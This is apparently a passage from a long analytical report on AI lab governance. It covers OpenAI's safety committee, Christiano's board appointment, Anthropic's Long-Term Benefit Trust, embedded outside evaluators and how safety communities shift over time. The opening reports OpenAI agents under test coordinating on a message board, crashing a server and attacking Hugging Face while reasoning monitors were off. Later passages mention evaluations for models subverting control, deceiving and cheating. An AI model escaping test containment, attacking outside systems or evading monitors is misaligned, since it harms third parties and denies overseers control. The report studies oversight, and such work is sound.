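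OpenAI had several warnings. The agents had been using an internal message board since 12 May. On 27 June the company's responders connected suspicious activity to the test the agents were taking, but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed a server on 4 July, OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later. The monitors that read models' reasoning weren't running on these tests. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face had made it public.

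Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the safety committee heard about any of the warnings. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation. But a committee that relies on the company for information can't learn what the company has failed to notice, and a veto over releases can't stop a model from escaping while OpenAI is testing it.

### The case for and against OpenAI's first year

OpenAI can point to the two formal requests for delay that Kolter described at the Musk trial. He said the committee had also caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. This is good evidence that the committee had some will to act. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had said which models were involved and how long each was delayed.

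Not For Private Gain checked 20 of OpenAI's commitments in September 2026. It rated five as met and eight as "presumed compliant", usually because there was no public evidence either way. It found that OpenAI might be breaking three, including the rule about considering only the mission. Most of the other four could not yet be judged.

The critics' most practical complaint is that the committee consists of part-time directors and has no known staff. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". If its chairman sees the nonprofit that way, it is unlikely to hire staff to check the company's work. It hasn't moved fast on grants either. Taylor announced a $25 billion commitment to health and to making society resilient to AI in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025),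 but by March 2026 the Foundation was planning to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, less than 1% of what its shares are worth.

The committee will also have to rule on standards that OpenAI was still writing. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model, Astra, was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability. That means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI hadn't updated its risk framework since April 2025, and the framework didn't specify the safeguards such a model would need.

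Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. OpenAI says this avoids "fragmented governance", and the argument has some merit. Toner and her colleagues had struggled to find out what the company was doing, and a director of the company has a right to know. But these nine people owe a duty to humanity as Foundation directors, and a duty to both humanity and shareholders as company directors.

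Several of the directors also have ties to companies that do business with OpenAI. D'Angelo, who was on the safety committee when OpenAI restructured, held shares in Cerebras, the chipmaker with the $20 billion contract. Taylor runs Sierra, an AI company that OpenAI lists as a partner. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are large OpenAI customers. These ties don't show that anyone voted wrongly, but an independent director's outside interests are supposed to hardly raise that question.

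### Paul Christiano's appointment

On 9 September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021, to its board and to the safety committee. It made him only a non-voting observer on the company's board, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reports that he joined that board as well. He therefore became the second director to serve only the nonprofit, about six weeks before the deadline in the California agreement.

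*OpenAI Report Card* suggests that choosing Christiano may have been a public relations move in the middle of an uproar. The timing looks convenient, but a company that only wanted good publicity could have chosen someone less alarming. Christiano wrote that he put the risk of a rapid acceleration in AI leading to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He said the industry, including OpenAI, wasn't on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices.

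The best reason for Christiano to accept was that the committee needed him. Kolter had been its only AI researcher, and a general, a lawyer and a technology executive can't easily tell whether the company's evidence about a model is any good. Christiano can also resign and explain why, which would hurt OpenAI much more than if a banker did the same. Some who defended his decision thought it sensible for a few careful people to join powerful institutions and give up some of their freedom to speak publicly, as long as others stay outside and can still speak freely.

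Richard Ngo was dismayed, and wrote that affiliation with OpenAI had led safety researchers, including himself and Christiano, to behave in "low-integrity ways". He resigned his membership of Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley where he considers Christiano the biggest influence on strategy. Ngo argues that safety researchers can't resist capture by AI companies unless they say plainly what those companies are doing, and that a director of such a company can't speak that plainly.

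Christiano's record partly supports this. When readers asked, he confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement in 2021 and had never said so publicly. He explained himself at length, and one of the people pressing him found the explanation reasonable. By the time he joined the US government's AI safety institute, he owned no OpenAI shares, so he had no financial stake in staying silent. Still, the job may one day require him to speak out against the company, and he had once kept quiet about something important.

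The appointment also limits Christiano's work for the government. He is still an adviser at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models, but he must now stay out of all model evaluations and anything else there that concerns OpenAI. The government probably needed him most for the evaluations.

On balance, accepting looks right if he is really prepared to leave. OpenAI had to appoint someone by late October, and most of the likely alternatives were less knowledgeable and less worried. Ngo blames this kind of marginal reasoning for what happened over the last decade.

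### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Christiano had already helped to oversee another AI company, Anthropic, as one of the first five trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. He left the trust in 2024 to join the government.

Anthropic described the Trust publicly in September 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. The Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, rising in stages to a majority. Anthropic must also tell the trustees in advance about certain actions that could significantly change the company.

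This avoids OpenAI's problem of overlapping boards, since the trustees don't run the business, but it probably also leaves them knowing less about it. Their main power is to elect the directors, who see the company's internal papers. By electing directors, a trust can change a company's direction over several years, but it can't halt an imminent release, as OpenAI's committee can.

The Trust's legal power also has a limit that the Foundation's doesn't. Anthropic said from the beginning that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The company called the arrangement an experiment and wanted to be able to change it if it failed. That is a fair reason, but it gives this power to the shareholders, whose interests the Trust is meant to resist. The Trust's protection therefore depends on how large the supermajority must be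 and who holds the votes.

The trustees have been slow to use what power they have. They took until May 2024 to choose their first director, Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent. A year later they chose Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. Both had run large companies, but neither had made a career in AI safety. Anthropic's scaling policy required the board to consult the Trust before making changes to the policy, and no trustee is known to have objected when the company dropped its promise to pause.

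The Trust is not publicly known to have ever opposed Anthropic's managers, so nobody can say whether it would survive a conflict like the one at OpenAI in 2023. Anthropic's employees now hold shares worth far more than those OpenAI's employees held then, so they have more to lose and might side with a popular chief executive even faster.

### The outside assessors

In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. Altman made a similar promise on 12 September. Both promises were meant to address the lack of information that had hampered almost every earlier safeguard.

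Anthropic began hosting independent evaluators in October, starting with METR, which began as a project of Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. According to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, METR sent six people and Anthropic can't veto what they publish. The terms were tighter for an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was based only on the company's own report. Anthropic could have blocked its publication, but removed nothing.

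OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR and three other organisations. Apollo Research will look for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control. Its terms, described in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), include a right to explain publicly what it couldn't do. Transluce, another nonprofit, is checking how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and cheating, and set out its conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire studies what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work.

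| Assessor | Access | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Its own conclusions. Anthropic may remove non-public information, and METR may say that it did and whether this affected the findings. |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with access limited to agreed areas | Two reports. OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it formally or Apollo can establish it independently. |
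| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model | Results on released models only. OpenAI may ask to remove non-public information, and Transluce may say if this mattered. |

The first results from Anthropic show both the value and the limits of outside review. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But it also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which a company would be unlikely to publicise itself. In a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other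 developers. As a result, readers can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusion.

They therefore have to trust METR, and not everyone does. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares offices at Constellation with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would disqualify some of METR's staff, and that METR has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. The second point is more serious. METR published the finding about the threshold, which suggests that friendship hasn't silenced it, but it has no legal power and Anthropic can dismiss it.

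The pilot at OpenAI falls well short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to bring OpenAI into the conversation before discussing anything substantial, which would deter anyone with something awkward to report. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. By 4 December Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the work to "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says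 OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, though EconoTimes isn't the most reliable outlet.

Better access wouldn't solve everything. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it is too early to talk of "auditing" because nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI would try to escape human control. An accountant can check a company's books against agreed rules, but METR and Apollo are still working out what to look for. This also makes the redactions worrying, because other researchers can't improve methods they aren't allowed to see.

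Transluce will give its complete findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and can take disputes about access there too. The committee could then learn about unreleased models from people outside the company, and it has the power to halt a release based on what it learns. Unless OpenAI gives the committee a staff, a few part-time directors will have to read the findings themselves.

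## How research communities change: persuasion, selection and incentives

A safety committee can do only what its members are willing to do, and opinion in this field has shifted a great deal since 2015. OpenAI began as a charity that published its research openly and became a company that keeps much of it secret. MIRI once hoped to build a superhuman AI and now asks governments to stop anyone from building one. Money is the obvious explanation for OpenAI's change, but it doesn't explain MIRI's well, because MIRI had no product to sell.

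### Three mechanisms and goal displacement

A community's opinions can change because evidence persuades its members. When this happens, members should be able to say what convinced them, and their views should change soon after the evidence appears. People with nothing to gain from the new view should also move towards it.

Selection changes a community's opinions by changing its membership. Suppose half of a laboratory's 100 employees worry about an AI catastrophe. Half of those worried employees resign, and the laboratory hires 300 people, of whom one in ten is worried. Now 55 of its 375 employees are worried, or about 15%, although nobody has changed their mind. If selection explains a shift in opinion, the people who leave should differ in opinion from those who stay, and should keep their opinions in their new jobs.

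Incentives such as pay, status and interesting work can affect which arguments people find convincing, even when nobody is lying. If they do, people should tend to change their minds after taking a job rather than before, and the views of researchers with the same evidence but different employers should diverge.

Sociologists also describe goal displacement, in which a means becomes an end. In *Political Parties* (1911), the classic source for the idea, Robert Michels argued that Europe's socialist parties had built large organisations to transform society, then grown cautious to protect them. Robert Merton used the term "displacement of goals" in a 1940 essay about officials who follow rules so faithfully that they forget what the rules are for. For an AI laboratory, the means might be a lead over competitors, which is supposed to give it influence over safety. The lead has become the goal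 if the laboratory defends it even when giving it up would do more for safety. Persuasion, selection or incentives could each cause this. Selection could do so, for instance, if a laboratory hired mostly people who wanted to beat its competitors.

### MIRI's changes of plan

MIRI's original mission, in 2000, was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's word for what people now call aligned. In a talk posted online in 2011, he still said that someone had to build such an AI and that "someone" was his institute. In 2013 MIRI gave up its annual conference and its rationality courses to concentrate on mathematics. It also changed its mission to making sure that smarter-than-human AI had a good effect on the world, and building one itself only "as necessary".

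The mathematics was about basic concepts, such as how an agent can reason about a world that contains the agent. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, calls the aim "deconfusion", which means being able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. One result, logical induction, is a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. Soares valued it because a few years earlier nobody could have written down any theory of how to do this, though he didn't expect engineers to use it.

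In 2017 MIRI began a second line of research. Its staff wrote software to test their intuitions and looked for an alternative to gradient descent, the gradual adjustment developers use to train neural networks. They wanted a method whose results people could understand from the start. *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* attributes the move to "recent changes to our overall picture of the strategic landscape". Soares adds that many of his colleagues were alarmed by the speed of progress in machine learning, and that MIRI had more money than before.

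The next year MIRI stopped publishing most of its results. Soares was worried that an insight into alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and he thought this was hard to predict. A discovery like interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds, would be safe to publish because it makes a computer's answers more trustworthy without making it faster. But probability theory was central to the invention of modern image recognition, and nobody could have foreseen this when the theory was new. MIRI's researchers had also noticed that they shied away from ideas that might turn out to be dangerous, and that they thought more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussions private.

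MIRI expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit, get scientific feedback and raise money. This is good evidence that it wasn't simply following rewards, though Soares also wrote that MIRI could now afford the policy because money was less of a constraint. He saw a benefit in researchers feeling less pressure to justify their intuitions to a wide audience, but that pressure also helps outsiders catch mistakes. In December 2020 Soares reported that the research begun in 2017 had made limited progress and that senior staff had become more pessimistic about it.

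In 2018 Soares insisted that by alignment research "we really genuinely don't mean outreach", but in 2023 MIRI made policy and communications its main work. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* explains that it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to halt frontier AI development. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the institute's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, says that ChatGPT had made politicians and the public much more willing to discuss extinction. Replying to a forum post by Roko, a member of MIRI's communications team said that the institute was doing much less alignment research than before and had set up new teams for communications and technical governance.

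Some readers of Bourgon's update doubted the change. One said MIRI had probably recruited its staff for their technical knowledge and optimism about solving alignment, and asked whether they could turn to policy. Another expected MIRI to have little political influence but to succeed in discouraging technical research. A third warned that movements that seek converts usually drift from their original purpose.

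Persuasion explains most of this history. MIRI gave reasons for each change that referred to recent events. Yudkowsky and Soares were senior figures before and after the move to advocacy, and Bourgon had already been chief operating officer, so new leaders with different opinions don't explain the change. The membership changed largely because the leaders had chosen a different kind of work. Nor was MIRI desperate for money, since MIRI (2024) reports just over two years of reserves, more than it usually had before past fundraisers. The public attention that followed ChatGPT may have made advocacy more appealing. But MIRI gave up two research programmes, which an organisation that had come to treat its research as an end in itself probably wouldn't have done.

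This doesn't show that MIRI was right each time. It spent about three years on research that few outsiders could examine, and publishing it might have revealed the problems sooner.

### The dispute over MIRI's early plan

Ngo's critics have cited MIRI's first plan against him. In an earlier essay, he praised the clear thinking of the community around Yudkowsky and blamed much of what followed on Open Philanthropy and effective altruism. Wei Dai replied that MIRI had been bad at strategy too. Its plan, which Dai had opposed since 2004, was to build a self-improving AI with a small team that might include only one philosopher. Dai wrote that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more money in 2016, the money would have funded that attempt.

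Ngo asked for evidence that the plan was still in place in 2016. Dai had no document from that year, so he relied on statements from around 2013, the lack of a clear retraction, and an account from Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and had told him the institute was recruiting for a serious push towards AGI.

Oliver Habryka, who had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, remembered a different plan, which was to make progress on alignment, build up a research field and help important decision-makers think more clearly. He agreed they had discussed "pivotal acts", drastic steps that would stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. But he thought advising whoever builds a powerful AI on how to use it was very different from planning to build it yourself. Taylor recalled discussions about using an AI to melt all the world's graphics processors.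 When she suggested using AI to earn billions of dollars, her colleagues told her it had to be something much bigger. She thought it was unclear how much of this MIRI expected to do itself.

Dai is clearly right about the early years, because Yudkowsky stated the plan in public. The evidence for 2016 is weaker, although Ngo himself writes in *What just happened?* that, as he understands it, MIRI had tried to justify building AGI. Ngo's better defence is that the plan could fail without doing much harm, since MIRI meant to solve the theory before building anything. MIRI never solved the theory or built the AI. Dai worried that a team would wrongly believe it had solved the theory, and MIRI never got far enough to test that.

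### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024 because of a decision by the University of Oxford, not because its researchers had changed their minds. According to the institute, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020, then decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. In the institute's final report, Anders Sandberg, one of its longest-serving researchers, blamed "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". He wrote that the institute's fast, flexible way of working had clashed with the university's rules, but admitted that the institute should have put more effort into its relationship with the faculty. The university said only that it had made the decision after considering how best to organise its research.

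The freeze began before the public learned of two scandals that some commentators suspected had prompted a reaction against the institute. Bostrom apologised in January 2023 for a racist email he had written in the 1990s, and Bankman-Fried's fraud damaged the reputation of effective altruism. Both may have made the institute harder to defend.

A hiring freeze is a simple form of selection, because people leave for ordinary reasons and nobody replaces them. Some of those who left the institute went to AI companies. Allan Dafoe, who founded its AI governance group, joined DeepMind in 2021, and the group became an independent nonprofit. When the institute closed, researchers lost one of the few places in a university where they could work full-time on the long-term risks of AI. Sandberg's complaint is close to Merton's original example of officials who put rules ahead of the purpose of those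 rules, but the faculty hasn't given a detailed account of its side.

### What OpenAI's vocabulary shows

OpenAI's publications record a change in how it presents itself. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, collected 424 articles from OpenAI's website, dated from December 2015 to July 2025, and searched 180 of its research publications. They counted words belonging to 75 concepts, grouping variants such as "safe" and "safely". They also used software to cluster phrases with similar meanings, then labelled the clusters by hand and read the passages about ethics. These are some of their counts for the website:

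| Word | 2017 | 2019 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safety | 16 | 121 | 64 | 687 |
| Risk | 0 | 19 | 45 | 386 |
| Policy | 143 | 27 | 20 | 122 |
| Alignment | 0 | 5 | 57 | 40 |
| Ethics | 0 | 2 | 0 | 7 |

"Policy" was common in both 2017 and 2024, but its meaning changed. In 2017 OpenAI's researchers usually used it in the reinforcement learning sense, for the rule by which an AI chooses its next action. By 2024 the company often wrote about usage policies and policy proposals. "Safety" changed more gradually. The early articles mentioned concrete safety problems, and in 2019 many uses of the word came from Safety Gym, a set of simulated training environments. In 2023 and 2024 the word appeared more often beside "risk" and "committee", and by 2025 beside "testing" and "check".

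Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into a narrower concern with safety, and they accuse it of ethics-washing, or using moral language to protect its reputation. Their figures only partly support this. OpenAI rarely wrote about ethics on its website, peaking at seven mentions in 2024, so it can't have dropped a vocabulary it never used much. Some of those seven come from an announcement about a new compliance officer, who had been Uber's chief ethics and compliance officer.

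The counts also don't allow for how much OpenAI published each year, but comparing two words within the same year avoids this problem. OpenAI used "safe" and "safety" about as often as "alignment" in 2022, and 17 times as often in 2024. So the emphasis did change, at least on the website. Most of the change had happened by the end of 2023, before Sutskever, Leike and many other safety researchers left, so their departures didn't cause it. A more likely cause is that after ChatGPT the company was writing for customers and governments, who care more about whether a product is safe than about an unsolved research problem.

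The research papers also suggest that OpenAI adapted its language to its readers. About 17% of the papers mentioned ethics, compared with 4% of the web articles. Of the three papers that used the word most, OpenAI wrote two with outside organisations. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, who both later left for competitors, wrote the third, so selection may also have contributed.

The study covers only texts that one company chose to publish, so it can't show whether employees became less worried about AI or whether other AI companies' language changed in the same way.

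### How the safety community sustains itself

In a study that first appeared in 2023, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined the whole AI safety community through four of its activities: online forums and careers advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. Its activities reinforce one another, and its members carry its ideas into companies, universities and government.

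They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, decides to work on AI risk and takes a job building language models. Persuasion, selection and incentives could all affect this student. The books and forums present arguments, and careers advice steers people who accept them towards particular employers. Prizes and grants reward work on questions the community considers important. In 2022 Bankman-Fried's foundation greatly increased the funding for such work.

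The study describes the community but doesn't follow real people through their careers, so it can't show how much each mechanism contributes. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to examine other groups in depth, such as researchers who focus on AI's present harms. Most academic fields train, fund and hire people who share their methods, so without a comparison it is hard to know whether AI safety is unusual. When someone shared the paper on LessWrong, one member replied that the introduction was hard to read and that he couldn't find its main point, which doesn't answer the paper's argument.

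Some members make similar criticisms of their own field. A commenter on *What just happened?* wrote that younger researchers had copied work on AI control, which aims to prevent an AI from doing harm even if it tries to. In the commenter's account, the group that led this work had reasons specific to its own situation, which many newcomers never learned because they were on short grants and training programmes where they were expected to start running experiments within days. If the commenter is right, this is a small example of goal displacement, because the newcomers kept using a method without knowing what it was for.

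### Who left and where the jobs are

Departures are the best evidence of selection at the laboratories. Anthropic's founders took a group of safety-minded people out of OpenAI within a few months. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the safety of AGI, of whom only about 16 remained. He described those who left as "individually giving up". Kokotajlo is a critic who had himself left OpenAI, but his account fits the prediction that people who leave keep their opinions. Leike, for example, kept working on alignment at Anthropic.

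People also leave for reasons unrelated to their views. Ngo says he left OpenAI mainly because the company dissolved his team, and that he could have stayed but with much less freedom to choose his research. Employees who had already earned valuable shares could afford to resign on principle, but colleagues who agreed with them may not have been able to. The non-disparagement agreements also kept some people who left before May 2024 from explaining why.

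Industry's growing share of AI research shows how strong the incentives to join companies had become. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Companies' share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. A researcher who wanted to study the strongest models therefore had a scientific reason to join a company as well as a financial one. These figures don't measure whether joining a company changed anyone's beliefs.

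### Credit for restraint

Jan Kulveit's research group in Prague, ACS, turned down such rewards. At a retreat in early 2023, its members discussed how language models might improve if they had space to write out their reasoning, and how to build software around them that would let them carry out tasks. These seemed to be easy ways to make AI more capable, so the group published nothing about them and went back to theory. Kulveit thinks that pursuing the ideas would have made its members richer and better known. Instead, ACS had trouble keeping staff and getting funding from 2023 to 2025.

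Kulveit also argues that the field notices integrity mainly in people who have first done something less cautious. Kokotajlo, for example, became widely known for leaving OpenAI, but someone with better foresight would never have joined, and hardly anyone would have heard of them.

Another commenter replied that he could probably earn ten times as much working on capabilities, but did not see turning this down as a real sacrifice because he cared much more about not dying. Kulveit accepted that he and perhaps tens of people he knows can think this way without harm, but doubted that most people can. In his view, people's beliefs shift until the profitable choice seems harmless or even helpful, so few ever decide to endanger the world for money. He thought intelligent people just produce cleverer justifications. He would rather change the rewards than rely on self-sacrifice.

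Ngo agreed with most of this description but drew a different conclusion. He was writing for the few people who are close to being able to resist, because he thought a few good leaders would make resisting easier for others. He believed that a community that gives credit for restraint would achieve more in the long run, even if it had to stay small and exclude people who can't bear to lose money and status. He admitted that Ben Hoffman's case supports Kulveit's view, since Hoffman warned about OpenAI in 2017 and most of the field took little notice. He also acknowledged that he was recommending sacrifice from a comfortable position, having gained money and prestige by working at OpenAI.

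It is hard to give people credit for things they didn't do, because anyone can claim to have held back. One reader suggested publishing a hash of each dangerous idea, a short code that reveals nothing about the text but can later prove that it existed. Others pointed out that having an idea is usually a small part of making it work, and that proving you had a good version could take a lot of writing and even experiments. Someone could also register hundreds of guesses and reveal only those that came true. Another reader proposed withholding credit from people who do harm, which may be easier, though the field would first have to agree on what was harmful.

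Kulveit's group has been growing reasonably fast since its funding increased in 2026. He doesn't think this weakens his argument, and he is probably right, since funders may have liked the group's published work rather than its decision to keep some ideas private. Ngo's answer could work for a small group of researchers who know one another well. It is less useful in a large field, where grantmakers and employers can mostly judge only what they see.

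### Mechanisms at the laboratories

Persuasion best explains why OpenAI's leaders came to want so much compute, since Sutskever changed his mind about it after large experiments succeeded. DeepMind's leaders later accepted large language models despite their commitment to a different approach. So people followed the evidence even when it contradicted their earlier views. Incentives better explain the size of the founders' shares, which the evidence can't explain.

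Selection probably did more to change OpenAI after 2020, because many of the people most likely to object left while the company was hiring thousands of others. It also made later changes easier, since fewer of the staff remembered the original promises and cared about them.

Selection is a weaker explanation for Anthropic, because most of its leaders have been there since the beginning. However, Karnofsky, who led the rewrite that dropped the promise to pause, joined only in 2025. New evidence explains only part of that rewrite, because Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise. Incentives or goal displacement therefore seem more likely explanations than persuasion alone. The delay of November 2026 suggests that the goal of keeping its lead hasn't completely replaced Anthropic's original purpose, though a six-week delay is weak evidence.

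The evidence isn't enough to show how far sincere persuasion, rather than incentives, led safety researchers to help scale up language models. Ngo's admission about prestige is good evidence only about his own case.

### Career data that would separate the mechanisms

Researchers could measure selection by surveying a laboratory's staff twice, including the people who leave. Suppose that each person rates their worry about AI from 0 to 10. The change in the average is then:

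(S₁ − S₀) + e(E − S₁) + l(S₀ − L)

S₀ and S₁ are the average ratings of the people who stay, at the earlier and later dates. E is the newcomers' average rating, and e is their share of the later staff. L is the leavers' average rating, measured before they go, and l is their share of the earlier staff.

For example, a hypothetical laboratory has 100 employees with an average worry rating of 6.2. Forty employees with an average of 8 leave, and the average among the 60 who stay falls from 5 to 4.5. The laboratory then hires 240 people with an average of 3, which brings its overall average down to 3.3. Of the 2.9-point drop, 1.2 comes from the departures, 1.2 from the newcomers and 0.5 from people changing their minds. Selection, through departures and hiring, would account for more than four-fifths of the change.

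The 0.5 could still reflect either persuasion or incentives. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know when each person's opinion changed and when they received job offers, promotions and shares. They could compare people who joined a laboratory with similar people who turned down an offer. Many of the dates are already available in forum posts and job histories, but companies would have to provide the pay data.

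Anthropic's share sale offers another test. As employees become free to sell, some will sell most of their shares and others will keep theirs. If the sellers become more critical of the company than colleagues who kept their shares and had held similar opinions, incentives had probably been affecting what the sellers believed, or at least what they were willing to say. Anonymous surveys before and after the sales could help to show which. The comparison would be imperfect, because people who already had doubts might sell sooner.
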